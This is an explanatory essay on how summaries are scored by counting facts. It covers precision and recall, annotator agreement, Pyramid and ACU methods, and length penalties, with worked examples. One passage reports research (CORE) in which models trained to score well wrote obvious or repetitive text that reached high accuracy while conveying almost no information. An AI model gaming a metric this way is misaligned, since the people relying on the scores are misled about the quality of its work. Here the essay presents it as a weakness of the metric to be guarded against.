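Other researchers use the same names for different ratios. *Consultation Checklists* (Savkov, Moramarco and colleagues, 2022) defines precision as the share of generated items that are correct, and *Beyond Precision* (2026) defines "factual precision" as the share of claims that retrieved evidence supports. Both ratios are called accuracy in the 2021 scheme, so under either definition the Alder candidate's precision would be 0.67 instead of 0.50.

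*An Investigation of Evaluation Metrics for Automated Medical Note Generation* (Ben Abacha, Michalopoulos and colleagues, 2023) divides the same count of correct facts by the number of facts in the candidate for precision and by the number in the reference for recall. This works only if every fact counted as correct is also in the reference. The Alder candidate contains three of the reference's five facts, but its recall would be 4/5 if an annotator also counted the opening year, which is not in the reference, as correct.

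### A rule for repeats

The 2021 instructions to the doctors contain no rule for repeated facts, such as the Alder candidate's second mention of the closure. The choice of rule changes every score:

| Treatment of the repeat | Precision | Recall | F-score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Add it to G only | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Add it to G, R&G and C | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

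Under the last rule, repeating a fact raises the candidate's recall to 0.80 even though the repeat adds nothing new, and three more such repeats would push recall above 1. Adding the repeat only to G penalises the candidate, but it lowers accuracy although the repeated fact is true.

This matters more when developers train models to score well. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied automatic scoring methods that split a text into claims and report the share that a knowledge source supports, which is again accuracy. Models they trained to write obvious or repetitive text scored over 80 percent while conveying almost no information. Ten more mentions of the bridge's closure, each counted as correct, would raise the Alder candidate's accuracy from 0.67 to 0.88.

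CORE is a filter that selects claims before they are checked. It gives informative claims priority over obvious ones. It also never keeps two claims if one follows from the other, which removes partial repeats. For example, "the bridge closed" adds nothing to "the bridge closed on Monday", though the two are different facts.

In *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) use a simpler rule, counting each repeated unit once. Their example is a sentence about the footballer Ronaldo playing for Corinthians and winning two trophies there. Their software attaches the club to each trophy, producing four units from three pieces of information. On 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, removing duplicates brought scores closer to those based on human judgement. The repeats in the Ronaldo example come from how the software splits the sentence, so the test is weaker evidence about texts that repeat themselves.

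Counting each fact once is still the best rule for human annotators, because precision, recall and accuracy then keep their meanings. Redundancy is better penalized in a separate figure, such as the share of mentions that are repeats (one in seven for the Alder candidate). A repeated error should also count once. Ben Abacha and colleagues note that an error that appeared twice could count twice when their annotators highlighted wrong phrases instead of listing facts.

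### Ten reports, four systems and three doctors

Moramarco and colleagues took their texts from MTSamples, a public collection of sample medical reports. Each report comes with a short description, which served as the reference. Reports average 589 words and descriptions 21, and the descriptions mostly copy phrases or whole sentences from the report. The researchers selected ten reports and had four systems summarize each one:

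- Lead-3 copies the first three sentences of the report.
- Bert-Ext picks out existing sentences from anywhere in the report.
- Pegasus-CNN writes its own text and had learned to summarize from news articles.
- Bart-Med also writes its own text, but had trained on 2,576 other reports and descriptions from MTSamples.

Three general practitioners judged all 40 summaries. They worked for Babylon Health, which also employed three of the four researchers. The researchers acknowledged in the instructions that the definition of a "medical fact" was vague and left it "up to your interpretation". They had considered listing the types of fact to count, but the reports came from too many medical specialties.

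Instead, the doctors had two worked examples to follow, which are not quite consistent. One counts "2 year old female" as a single fact, even though it gives both an age and a sex. The same example counts the three things the child came to have checked as three separate facts.

The table shows the averages across the three doctors.

| System | Precision | Recall | F-score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
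| Lead-3 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Bert-Ext | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Pegasus-CNN | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.97 |
| Bart-Med | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

Bart-Med included almost everything in the references, but about four in ten of its facts were not in them. Those extra facts were all true, since its accuracy was perfect. Its precision is low because it wrote more than the person who wrote the description. Recall divided by precision equals G/R, the ratio of facts in the candidate to facts in the reference, which is roughly 1.7 for Bart-Med. None of the four scores measures whether the extra facts were padding or useful detail.

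Pegasus-CNN lost its 0.03 of accuracy on a single summary, in which a patient's weight "dropped from 201 pounds to 201 pounds". Moramarco and colleagues describe this as one numerical error, the only false information the doctors found. But in the same summary she lost 24 pounds in the past month, whereas in the report she lost 3 pounds that month and 24 in total. An annotator who compared every number would have found this second error.

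### How finely to split a fact

The doctors agreed poorly on the counts but well on the scores calculated from them. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for all three doctors and for the pairs that agreed most and least.

| | All three doctors | Highest pair | Lowest pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| G | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| R&G | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
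| Precision | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| F-score | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.79 |

Moramarco and colleagues attribute the low figures to granularity, meaning how finely each doctor split the text. For example, one sentence describes an 83-year-old diabetic woman who has come in to ask for diabetic foot care. The first doctor found two facts in it, the patient's description and her request. The second found five: her age, her diabetes, her sex, her visit that day and her request. The third found three, treating age and sex as one fact.

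(The explanation in the paper does not quite fit this example. It describes the first two doctors as the ones who split finely, but here the first doctor split least of all.)

These differences cancel out if an annotator splits everything equally finely. Someone who divided every Alder fact in two would count 10 facts in the reference, 12 in the candidate and 6 in common. Precision would be 6/12 and recall 6/10, the same as before.

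Precision rises if the annotator splits matched text more finely than unmatched text. Suppose a candidate summary has two facts, one of which is in the reference, so its precision is 1/2. If the annotator splits the matched fact into three and leaves the other whole, precision becomes 3/4.

If the reference mentioned only the request for foot care, the precision of the sentence about foot care would be 1/2 for the first doctor, 1/5 for the second and 1/3 for the third. If the reference gave only the patient's age, sex and diabetes, the figures would be 1/2, 3/5 and 2/3, so the first doctor's precision would go from the highest of the three to the lowest.

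The high alphas suggest that such imbalances mostly evened out over the 40 summaries. But alpha can be high even when the annotators' scores aren't interchangeable, because it compares their disagreement with the spread of the scores, and these systems scored far apart. For the same ten Bart-Med summaries, the first doctor's counts gave an average precision of 0.65 and the third's gave 0.55, a larger difference than the one between Bert-Ext and Lead-3 in the averages. Comparing systems judged by the same people is therefore safer than comparing a precision of 0.60 in one study with 0.55 in another.

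Ben Abacha and colleagues found a similar pattern in longer medical notes. On 20 samples, pairs of annotators rarely reached the same number of correct facts, and their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.12. But their counts correlated at 0.79, so they mostly rose and fell together. We would expect this if each annotator counted facts at their own fairly steady level of detail.

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, tested the effect of granularity on a much larger scale, with software in place of annotators. They took biographies by 12 language models, 500 from each, and split them into claims in seven ways. An automatic checker then measured the share of claims that Wikipedia supported. The coarsest method found 20.2 claims per biography and the finest 43.5, yet the average score was 33.0 percent with both. The scores of individual models did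 change:

| Author of the biographies | Coarsest splitting | Finest splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models | 33.0% | 33.0% |
| GPT-4 | 54.8% | 51.1% |
| InstructGPT | 43.2% | 40.1% |
| Alpaca 65B | 42.8% | 44.0% |

With finer splitting, seven models gained and five lost, and the changes happened to balance. InstructGPT and Alpaca 65B switched order between the two methods. Granularity may not be the only cause, because the score also penalizes short texts, and the coarsest method left Alpaca 65B with only about 11 claims per biography. The models are old, but the problem comes from the counting, so it would affect newer models too.

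Inaccurate splitting distorted the scores more than coarse or fine splitting did. Biographies split by a method that relied on a grammatical parser scored only 24.1 percent on average. For example, the method turned a mention of "civil rights" into the claim "Rights are civil", which Wikipedia is unlikely to support. Only 86 percent of the method's claims followed from the original sentences, so its mistakes lowered the biographies' scores.

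Granularity also determines how much credit a partly correct statement gets. "Repairs will take six months" can be counted as one false fact, or as one true fact (the bridge needs repairs) and one false fact (they will take six months). If the annotator counts two facts and splits the reference in the same way, the Alder candidate's precision rises from 0.50 to 0.57 and its recall from 0.60 to 0.67.

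TriQua counts the core of a statement as one unit and each qualifier, such as a date or a condition, as another. A population figure with a year and an exclusion makes three units, so if only the year is wrong, the score is 2/3 instead of 0. In the test on biographies, this method came closer to the human-based scores than judging each statement as a whole, as expected, since those scores were also calculated by counting small facts.

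### Getting annotators to split alike

More detailed instructions may not be enough to make annotators split text in the same way. In *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, Schmidt, Keim and Dennig (2025) revised their guidelines several times and still found that agreement varied widely. Their annotators disagreed about lists, conditions and whether each fact should repeat the context it depends on. "The dog was brown and very tall" could be one fact or two. The human comparison involved only two people and three German administrative documents, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

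Annotators can also start from the same list of facts. In *VISTA* (2025), they edited a machine-made list of the claims in a conversation. Their final lists overlapped well, with a mean F-score of 0.86 between pairs of annotators. Some of this agreement came from the shared starting list, because any claim that neither annotator changed counted as a match.

A list of facts made by a language model also depends on which model made it. Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2024), in *FactEHR*, had four language models split 2,168 clinical notes, and some produced 2.6 times as many facts per sentence as others. More facts didn't mean better coverage, since smaller models often left out important details or invented some. Researchers who use a model to split the text should therefore use the same one for every system they compare, and check a sample of its lists by hand.

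Savkov and colleagues replaced free counting with a checklist. One clinician listened to a recorded consultation and listed every fact in it. Software split each machine-written note into items at punctuation marks and conjunctions. Three other clinicians then marked each checklist item as present or absent and each item in the note as correct or incorrect. All three used the same R and G, so they could disagree only about which items were present or correct.

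The clinicians' alpha for whether an item was present was 0.739 when the researchers compared their marks item by item, and 0.969 when they compared only the totals. Two people can tick the same number of boxes but choose different ones, so agreement on totals makes annotators look more consistent than they are. The 2021 study compares only counts and the ratios between them, so its alphas would not show whether two doctors who each found three matches had found different ones.

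Whoever writes a checklist still has to decide how much detail counts as one item. When two clinicians each wrote checklists for the same ten consultations, 94 percent of the first clinician's items were also in the second's lists, but only 78 percent of the second's items were in the first's. The second clinician had probably written in more detail. But once a list is written, every system is scored against it, which matters most when the aim is to compare systems. The drawback is the time needed to write a list, which for a ten-minute consultation had 56 items on average and took about an hour.

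### Averaging F-scores

A study with several summaries can calculate an F-score for each summary and take the mean, or it can average precision and recall first and calculate one F-score from the two averages. The results usually differ. For Lead-3, the first doctor's counts gave an average precision of 0.42 and an average recall of 0.64. These averages give an F-score of 0.51, but the paper reports 0.49, the mean of the ten separate F-scores.

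The gap widens when some summaries are too short and others too long. Suppose two summaries are each compared with a reference containing five facts. The first summary has one fact, which is in its reference, so its precision is 1.00 and its recall is 0.20. The second has 25 facts, including all five in its reference, so its precision is 0.20 and its recall is 1.00. Each summary has an F-score of 0.33, so the average F-score is also 0.33. But average precision and average recall are both 0.60, so the F-score calculated from those averages is 0.60, much higher than either summary's own score.

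In *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, Opitz and Burst (2019) proved that, for classification programs, the F-score computed from average precision and average recall is never lower than the average of the individual F-scores, and that the difference can approach 0.5. The same algebra applies to summaries. The two methods can also rank systems differently.

In the medical study, both methods rank the systems in the same order, but the gaps between their scores differ. Bert-Ext leads Lead-3 by 0.06 in the published figures and by only about 0.03 when the F-score is computed from average precision and recall.

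Opitz and Burst recommend averaging the individual F-scores, and ask researchers at least to name the formula they used. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) adds that an F-score computed from average precision and average recall cannot be split into contributions from each class. With summaries, nobody could then trace a low result to the texts that caused it, which is a good reason to average the individual F-scores instead.

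### Limits of the 2021 study

Ten reports are too few to separate systems that are close together. If the F-score of one summary changed by 0.6, the system's average would move by 0.06, the published gap between Bert-Ext and Lead-3. The two systems tied at 0.51 for the third doctor. Moramarco and colleagues report no significance tests. Bart-Med's first place and Pegasus-CNN's last place are more convincing because they hold for all three doctors' F-scores.

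Each report also had only one reference, about 21 words long. With so few facts, one match more or fewer changes recall a lot. Another competent writer might also have chosen different facts. Bart-Med had an advantage because it had learned from thousands of descriptions in the same collection. Its recall of 0.98 shows that it could predict what such a description would contain. A doctor who needed something else from the report might have preferred one of the other systems.

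The results for accuracy are the weakest, because the doctors found false information in only one of the 40 summaries. The alpha of 0.87 for accuracy therefore depends almost entirely on how they scored that one summary. Errors were rare because two of the systems only copied sentences and the other two mostly did the same.

In a later study by some of the same researchers, *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues, 2022), five clinicians checked notes on 57 mock consultations against the recordings. They had many more errors to look for than in the earlier study, as the machine-written notes averaged 3.9 incorrect statements and 6.6 omissions each. Alpha was 0.54 for the number of incorrect statements and 0.37 for omissions.

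These are raw counts, so the fair comparison is with the earlier study's 0.25 to 0.55, not its 0.87. Dividing by the number of facts might have improved agreement, but probably by less than in 2021. Division cancels differences in how finely people split a text, but it doesn't cancel missed errors, because an annotator who overlooks an error raises C and leaves G unchanged. The researchers attributed the disagreement partly to such human error and partly to differences in how thoroughly clinicians take notes.

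Finally, these scores weight all facts equally. The Alder candidate loses 0.20 of recall by omitting the cost of the repairs, and it would have lost as much by omitting that nobody was hurt. Savkov and colleagues had their clinicians mark each item as critical, non-critical or irrelevant, so they could also calculate precision and recall for the critical items alone.

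## Weighting facts by how many human writers include them

Savkov and colleagues asked clinicians which facts were critical. In the Pyramid method, several people instead summarize the same source, and a fact gets more weight if more of them include it. Nenkova and Passonneau, then at Columbia University, proposed the method because they distrusted the coverage scores that DUC was using to compare systems.

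### What was wrong with coverage scores

For a coverage score, judges estimate, in steps of 20 percent, how much of each unit in a single reference the candidate conveys. It is hard to keep these estimates consistent. Suppose one unit of the Alder reference is "Repairs will take six weeks and cost 4 million dollars", and the candidate says only "Repairs will take six months". A judge could choose 0 percent because the candidate gives neither figure correctly, or 20 percent because it mentions repairs. Nenkova and Passonneau cite a 2002 study by Lin and Hovy in which judges matched their own earlier judgement only 82 percent of the time.

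*The Pyramid Method* (Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, 2007) reports that the units also varied in size, from short noun phrases to long sentences with several clauses. Judges were unsure when such units matched the candidate summary and how much context they could use to interpret them.

Relying on a single reference was a more basic fault. An analysis of the 2001 scores found that they depended more on the choice of reference than on the choice of system. Some systems also lost marks for including content that judges considered highly relevant but the reference writer had left out.

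### Building the pyramid

The Pyramid method starts with several references for the same source, all of about the same length. Annotators then work through these steps:

1. They find sentences in different references that have similar content.
2. Within those sentences, they mark the words that express the same meaning. Each shared meaning becomes a summary content unit (SCU), which is never longer than a clause, and the annotator labels it in their own words.
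3. They divide the remaining text, which only one writer's summary contains, into clauses. Each clause is also an SCU.
4. They give each SCU a weight equal to the number of references that express it.
5. They sort the SCUs into tiers, with the highest weight at the top.

In their summaries of one set of news articles about the Lockerbie bombing, all four writers reported that the authorities had accused two Libyans, so this SCU has a weight of 4. Three gave the year of the indictment, 1991, so the year has a weight of 3. The wording can differ. Here, one writer used "accused" and the others used "indicted".

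The tiers usually widen towards the bottom, which gives the method its name, because writers agree on a few facts and differ on the rest. Four summaries of 100 words contained between 34 and 40 different SCUs, and ten summaries contained about 60. The average weight measures how much the writers agreed. *Beyond Final Outcomes* (2026), a study of how groups of language models exchange information, uses the average weight to test an automatic measure of how much content several texts share.

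### The original and modified scores

Suppose three people summarize a longer report on the Alder bridge, and a candidate summary contains five facts, one of which appears in none of their summaries.

| Weight | SCUs in the pyramid | SCUs in the candidate | Weight the candidate earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 (outside the pyramid) | | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 5 | 8 |

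Both Pyramid scores divide the candidate's total weight by the highest total that a summary with a certain number of SCUs could earn. Researchers find this maximum by filling an imaginary summary from the top tier down. The two scores differ in how many SCUs the imaginary summary has:

- Original score: as many as the candidate, including those outside the pyramid.
- Modified score: as many as the average reference.

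The candidate has five SCUs. The five highest-weighted SCUs in the pyramid are the two with weight 3 and the three with weight 2, for a total weight of 12. The original score is therefore 8/12, or 0.67.

The modified score uses the average number of SCUs in a reference. The weights of all 11 SCUs add up to 18, and each point of weight is one appearance in one reference, so the three references average six SCUs each. The six highest-weighted SCUs have a total weight of 13, so the modified score is 8/13, or 0.62.

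Four of the candidate's five facts are in the pyramid, so its unweighted precision is 4/5, or 0.80, and its unweighted recall is 4/11, or 0.36. Recall is low even for the three references, which average only 6/11, because no writer included everything that the others did. The modified score avoids this problem by comparing the candidate with the best summary of normal length.

The weights matter when a candidate summary includes minor facts in place of major ones. If a weight-1 fact replaced its weight-3 fact, its unweighted precision and recall would not change, but its original score would fall to 6/12 and its modified score to 6/13.

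The scores also allow for several equally good summaries. An ideal summary with four SCUs has both SCUs from the top tier and any two of the three from the middle tier, so there are three ideal summaries.

The original score works like precision. A candidate containing only one weight-3 fact would have an original score of 3/3, or 1.00, but a modified score of 3/13, or 0.23. Adding two more facts from outside the pyramid would lower the example candidate's original score from 0.67 to 8/14, or 0.57, but would not change its modified score.

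The modified score therefore works only if something else limits length. A candidate that included all 11 SCUs would score 18/13, or 1.38. Nenkova and colleagues report that scores above 1 never occur in practice, but the summaries they studied had strict word limits.

Organisers of the DUC evaluations came to prefer the modified score because it is easier to calculate reliably. The original score requires annotators to count the facts that match nothing in the pyramid, and they had trouble deciding how finely to split those facts. Passonneau, McKeown and colleagues dropped the original score for this reason in *Applying the Pyramid Method in the 2006 Document Understanding Conference*. They lost little, because the two scores had a correlation of 0.96 across the previous year's 25 automatic systems.

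### How reliable the scores are

Annotators can disagree when they build the pyramid and when they match candidate summaries to it. Nenkova and Passonneau each built a pyramid from the same four summaries about Philippine Airlines, and their agreement had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81. They had invented the method, so other annotators might agree less. When they scored the four summaries with both pyramids, three of the scores differed by 0.03 or less and the fourth by 0.08.

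At DUC 2005, 26 volunteers with no training and little time matched candidate summaries against finished pyramids. For six topics, two people matched all 27 candidates independently, and their agreement (alpha) ranged from 0.49 to 0.68. Their modified scores agreed better, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.95, because two annotators can find different SCUs that add up to similar weights. On average, the two modified scores for a summary were 0.06 apart.

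Nenkova and colleagues treat 0.06 as the smallest meaningful difference in score. Changing the annotator can therefore shift a single summary's score by about as much as a real difference in content would, though averages over 20 topics are more stable.

The number of references matters at least as much. For three topics, the researchers added six student-written summaries to the four from DUC. They treated the scores from nine references as correct and checked how often pyramids with fewer references gave a different result.

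| References | Chance of a wrong comparison | Chance of reversing a real difference | Rank correlation with the nine-reference scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

A comparison is wrong if it shows a difference between two equally informative summaries, misses a real difference, or reverses one. With one reference, a summary's score could range from about 0.3 to nearly 0.8, depending on who wrote the reference. The researchers concluded that four or five references best balance stable scores against the work of annotation.

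The Philippine Airlines summaries show how scores based on fewer references can mislead. When Nenkova and Passonneau scored each of the four DUC summaries against the other three, the scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.43. Scoring them against nine references exactly reversed the order. The summary that had ranked first fell to last, with 0.52, because it lacked several facts that most of the new writers included, such as the airline's failed talks with Cathay Pacific.

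The case for five references is still weaker than it looks in the table. The smaller pyramids used references that were also in the nine-reference pyramid, so their scores had to approach that pyramid's scores as references were added. Two pyramids with entirely different writers would probably agree less. The perfect correlation for five references also comes from only three pyramids.

Teufel and van Halteren, who had studied a similar method, concluded that stable results need 20 to 30 references. Nenkova and colleagues attribute the higher number to a stricter test. If six systems scored from 0.64 to 0.69 and a second pyramid reversed their order, Teufel and van Halteren would count this as complete disagreement, but under the 0.06 rule the six systems would be tied both times. Five references are therefore enough to find clear differences, but not to rank systems with close scores.

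Automatic scores depend on references in a similar way. In *References Matter*, one variant of ROUGE needed five to ten references per article to rank systems as consistently as BERTScore, which compares meanings, did with one.

Scores also depend on the topic. In DUC 2006, the average modified score was 0.357 on the easiest topic and 0.065 on the hardest, so it makes no sense to compare the scores of systems that summarized different topics. On one of the hardest topics, the four best systems included the two strongest overall and one from the weakest group. Passonneau and colleagues found many more significant differences between systems in 2006 than in 2005, although they had cut the number of references from seven to four. They attribute this to better systems and better procedures, such as stricter rules for writing SCUs and a second team to review each set of annotations.

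### A lighter version for crowd workers

Building a pyramid takes trained people, and most later researchers chose simpler methods. Shapira, Gabay and colleagues (2019), in *Crowdsourcing Lightweight Pyramids for Manual Summary Evaluation*, redesigned the method for crowd workers. Two workers read each reference, and each wrote eight short statements of single facts. Software removed overlong statements and duplicates from the same reference, which left about 51 statements per topic from four references. The researchers sampled 32 of these, and five workers judged whether each one followed from the candidate summary. The score is the share of sampled statements that a majority judged to follow from the candidate.

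Nobody merges statements from different references or gives them weights. But if three writers include a fact, it can appear on the list three times, which makes it more likely to be sampled. In the Alder example, a complete unmerged list would have 18 statements, of which the candidate expresses eight. With random sampling, the candidate would average 8/18, or 0.44, which is a weighted recall. In practice the weighting is rougher, because workers write down only the facts they consider important.

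The researchers tested the method on data from DUC 2005 and 2006, which already had expert Pyramid scores. They also checked how well experts' responsiveness ratings (single marks for content) matched the Pyramid scores.

| Correlation with expert Pyramid scores | Lightweight Pyramid, crowd workers | Responsiveness, experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 2006 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

On the 2006 data, crowd workers using the lightweight Pyramid method came closer to the expert Pyramid scores than experts using rating scales did. This is good evidence that the lightweight method can substitute for the full one, but weaker evidence that it measures content better than responsiveness ratings do, because both Pyramid methods reward overlap with the same references.

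Repeating the crowd judgements for eight systems changed the systems' scores by 10 percent on average. In an earlier study with a similar design, crowd ratings of responsiveness changed by 24 percent.

Shapira and colleagues also tried to reduce the work involved, mostly without success. Using three workers per statement instead of five lowered the correlations by 6 to 8 points. Adding statements helped up to about 32 per topic, and adding topics still helped at 20, the most they had. For some topics, even 32 statements missed important information, which lowered the scores of systems that included it.

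### Dividing weights by length

Xiao, Beltagy and colleagues (2021), in *PRIMERA*, used SCUs to compare their own summarization model, PRIMERA, with two others, PEGASUS and LED. They took finished pyramids from DUC 2007 and from TAC 2008, the conference that succeeded DUC. Three annotators marked which SCUs each summary contained, and the researchers added up the weights to get a raw score. They then calculated:

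- "Recall" = raw score / length of the reference
- "Precision" = raw score / length of the candidate
- F-score = the harmonic mean of the two

These are densities (weight per word), not proportions of facts. Suppose the Alder candidate, with a weight of 8, has 40 words and the reference has 60. Its "precision" is 8/40, or 0.20, although four of its five facts are in the pyramid. Its "recall" is 8/60, or 0.13. Even the best choice of six SCUs, with a weight of 13, would have a "recall" of only 13/60, or 0.22. The figures also depend on the number of references, since more references allow higher weights.

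The F-score simplifies to twice the raw score divided by the combined length of the two texts. If two candidates earn the same weight, the shorter one always wins. This decided the order on TAC 2008, where the researchers evaluated 20 summaries per model and multiplied all the ratios by 100:

| Model | Raw score | "Recall" | "Precision" | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEGASUS | 8.7 | 9.1 | 9.4 | 9.1 |
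| PRIMERA | 8.5 | 8.9 | 10.0 | 9.3 |
| LED | 6.9 | 7.1 | 10.8 | 8.4 |

PEGASUS expressed slightly more of the important content, but PRIMERA has the higher F-score. Dividing raw scores by "precision" suggests that summaries averaged about 93 words for PEGASUS, 85 for PRIMERA and 64 for LED. LED has the highest "precision" and the lowest raw score because its summaries were short. The table doesn't show what share of each system's facts were relevant, so LED's 10.8 does not mean that about nine in ten of its facts were irrelevant.

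PEGASUS and PRIMERA are effectively tied on this dataset, since the gaps are so small and each system has 20 summaries. On DUC 2007, the choice of formula makes no difference, because PRIMERA leads with a raw score of 12.5, against 9.6 for LED and 6.0 for PEGASUS.

Xiao and colleagues divided by length because they had no count of the SCUs in each candidate, which the original Pyramid score requires. The modified score instead uses the average number of SCUs per reference. They could have calculated this from the weights in their data by dividing the pyramid's total weight by the number of references.

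### Atomic units from a single reference

Most summarization datasets have only one reference per source, so researchers can't weight facts by agreement between writers. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) designed a protocol for such datasets in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*. It uses atomic content units (ACUs), which are smaller than most SCUs and have no weights.

The researchers wrote the ACUs themselves. For each sentence of the reference, they wrote one unit for the main statement and another for each further fact, repeating only as much context as that fact needed. The Alder reference might give seven:

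- The Alder bridge closed.
- The Alder bridge closed on Monday.
- Inspectors found cracks.
- The cracks were in two cables.
- Repairs will take six weeks.
- Repairs will cost 4 million dollars.
- Nobody was hurt.

Crowd workers who had passed a test then decided whether each unit was present in the candidate. They could read the reference to help them interpret the units. The ACU score is the share of units present, so it measures recall. The Alder candidate contains five of the seven units and scores 0.71. This is higher than the 0.60 it scored when we counted five larger facts, because the finer list splits two of the facts it got right and neither of the two it missed.

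The researchers used this protocol to build RoSE (Robust Summarization Evaluation), a dataset of about 22,000 summary-level annotations of the output of 28 systems. The summarized texts are news articles from CNN/DailyMail and XSum and conversations from SamSum. Three workers judged most summaries, while one worker judged each of the 8,000 intended for developing automatic scores.

Alpha for the matching was about 0.75, compared with 0.49 for the crowd workers in SummEval. A yes/no question about one small fact leaves less room for personal standards than a five-point scale does. But the 0.75 doesn't measure agreement on how to write the units, since only one researcher wrote the list for each reference. In a pilot, workers agreed with each other to a similar degree when using lists by different writers, but this doesn't show whether the lists produced similar scores. Every system is scored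 against the same list, so an odd choice of units should not systematically favour one system.

Writing small units by hand is worthwhile mainly for judging individual summaries. Nawrath, Nowak and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation*, used software to match candidate summaries with either human-written units or whole reference sentences. Both methods ranked systems almost equally well. For ranking short summaries of the same article, the correlation with human scores was 0.70 with human-written units and 0.37 with whole sentences.

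### Correcting for length

A recall score rewards long summaries, so Liu, Fabbri and colleagues also report a normalized version. If the candidate is no longer than the reference, its score stays the same. If it is longer, they multiply the score by

exp((1 − candidate length / reference length) / α)

where exp is the exponential function and α sets how mild the penalty is. (It has nothing to do with Krippendorff's alpha.) Take a candidate with a score of 0.60 that is 50 percent longer than its reference. With the α of 2 that the researchers used for CNN/DailyMail, the score falls to 0.47. With the 0.5 they used for SamSum, it would fall to 0.22.

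The correction changes the order of the systems considerably. On CNN/DailyMail, a system called GLOBAL had the lowest ACU score of the 12, at 0.364, but also the shortest summaries, at 55.5 words. After normalization it rose to fifth. GSum, whose summaries averaged 77.6 words, dropped from second place to fourth.

The correction, which the researchers describe as a redundancy penalty, reduces the score for any extra words, including those that give new and useful facts. They also chose each α so that the normalized score would no longer correlate with length. If longer summaries in a dataset are more informative, this removes part of a true difference. The researchers also report the plain score next to the average length, so readers can decide how much to value brevity.

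### Four ways of asking about the same summaries

Liu, Fabbri and colleagues then compared the ACU protocol with three others on 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. In the other three, workers rated each summary from 1 to 5. For each protocol, the table gives the correlation between systems' average scores and the average length of their summaries.

| Protocol | What workers saw with the summary | What they judged | Correlation with length |
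|---|---|---|---|
| Prior preference | Nothing | How good it seemed as a summary of some longer article | 0.83 |
| Source-based | The article | Whether it had all the key points and only those | 0.88 |
| Reference-based | The reference | How similar its information was | −0.55 |
| Normalized ACU | The reference and its units | Whether each unit was present | −0.30 |

Reading the article made little difference to how the systems ranked. The 12 systems ranked almost the same in the source-based ratings as in the prior preferences, with a correlation of 0.93, even though workers giving prior preferences could not know what the article said. Source-based and reference-based ratings should both measure the choice of content, but their correlation was −0.25.

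One explanation is that workers judged by general impression and liked longer texts. Another is that longer summaries included more of the key points, so both sets of ratings were right. The researchers looked at four workers who had each rated about 20 articles. Their source-based ratings had a correlation of 0.40 with their own prior preferences and only 0.19 with other workers' source-based ratings. This favours the first explanation, but four workers are a small sample. The low agreement on source-based ratings (an alpha of 0.22) would also keep the correlation between workers low.

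The comparison covers only 12 systems, so a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 in either direction to be statistically significant, and the negative figures in the table may be due to chance. The researchers had also tuned the normalized ACU score to ignore length, so its weak relationship with length is expected. This tuning may partly explain why the score had almost no correlation with the ratings that favoured long summaries.

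The protocols also gave different results for GPT-3, which wrote its summaries without training on this dataset. BART and BRIO were trained on it, and T0 was trained on many tasks, including summarization.

| Writer | Prior preference | Source-based | Reference-based | ACU score | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.72 | 3.76 | 2.74 | 0.27 | 69.5 |
| BART | 3.58 | 3.52 | 2.93 | 0.37 | 69.5 |
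| BRIO | 3.51 | 3.49 | 3.07 | 0.43 | 66.4 |
| T0 | 3.33 | 3.24 | 2.84 | 0.30 | 61.6 |
| Human reference | 2.85 | 2.94 | | | 54.9 |

GPT-3 ranked first when workers did not see the reference and last when they compared summaries with the reference. Length can't explain its lead over BART, since both averaged 69.5 words. Workers may have preferred its style, or its choice of content, which differed from the reference's.

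The human references came last in both columns where workers rated them, so an ACU score measures how closely a system's summary matches a text that these workers liked less than any machine summary. References that readers prefer to machine summaries, such as those in the 2026 study by Liu and colleagues, would make a better target than the news site's highlights.

### When a candidate makes a different good choice

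One article in the comparison is about a football match in which the Arsenal goalkeeper, David Ospina, collided with the Chelsea player Oscar. The reference summary includes the collision, the referee's refusal to give Chelsea a penalty, and Oscar's replacement by Didier Drogba at half-time. GPT-3's summary omits the replacement but includes that Oscar may have had concussion and that television pundits thought the referee was wrong. No ACU covers these two details, although they are reasonable to include. GPT-3's summary had an ACU score of 0.33, against 0.77 for BRIO's. Workers who rated both summaries against the article gave GPT-3's 4.00 and BRIO's 3.33.

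The matching was not perfect either. GPT-3's summary never names Ospina and refers only to "the opposing goalkeeper". The workers still credited it with stating that Ospina plays for Arsenal, but not that he is a goalkeeper.

With more references, a fact that one writer omits can still have weight if another includes it. The concussion would have had a weight of 1 if one of three writers had mentioned it. But no practical number of references will contain every fact a writer could reasonably include. Van Halteren and Teufel collected 50 summaries of a single 600-word text, and the last ones they added still contained new facts. Agreement between writers is also an imperfect guide to importance. A detail that is important to one group of readers may have no weight if the writers have a general audience in mind.

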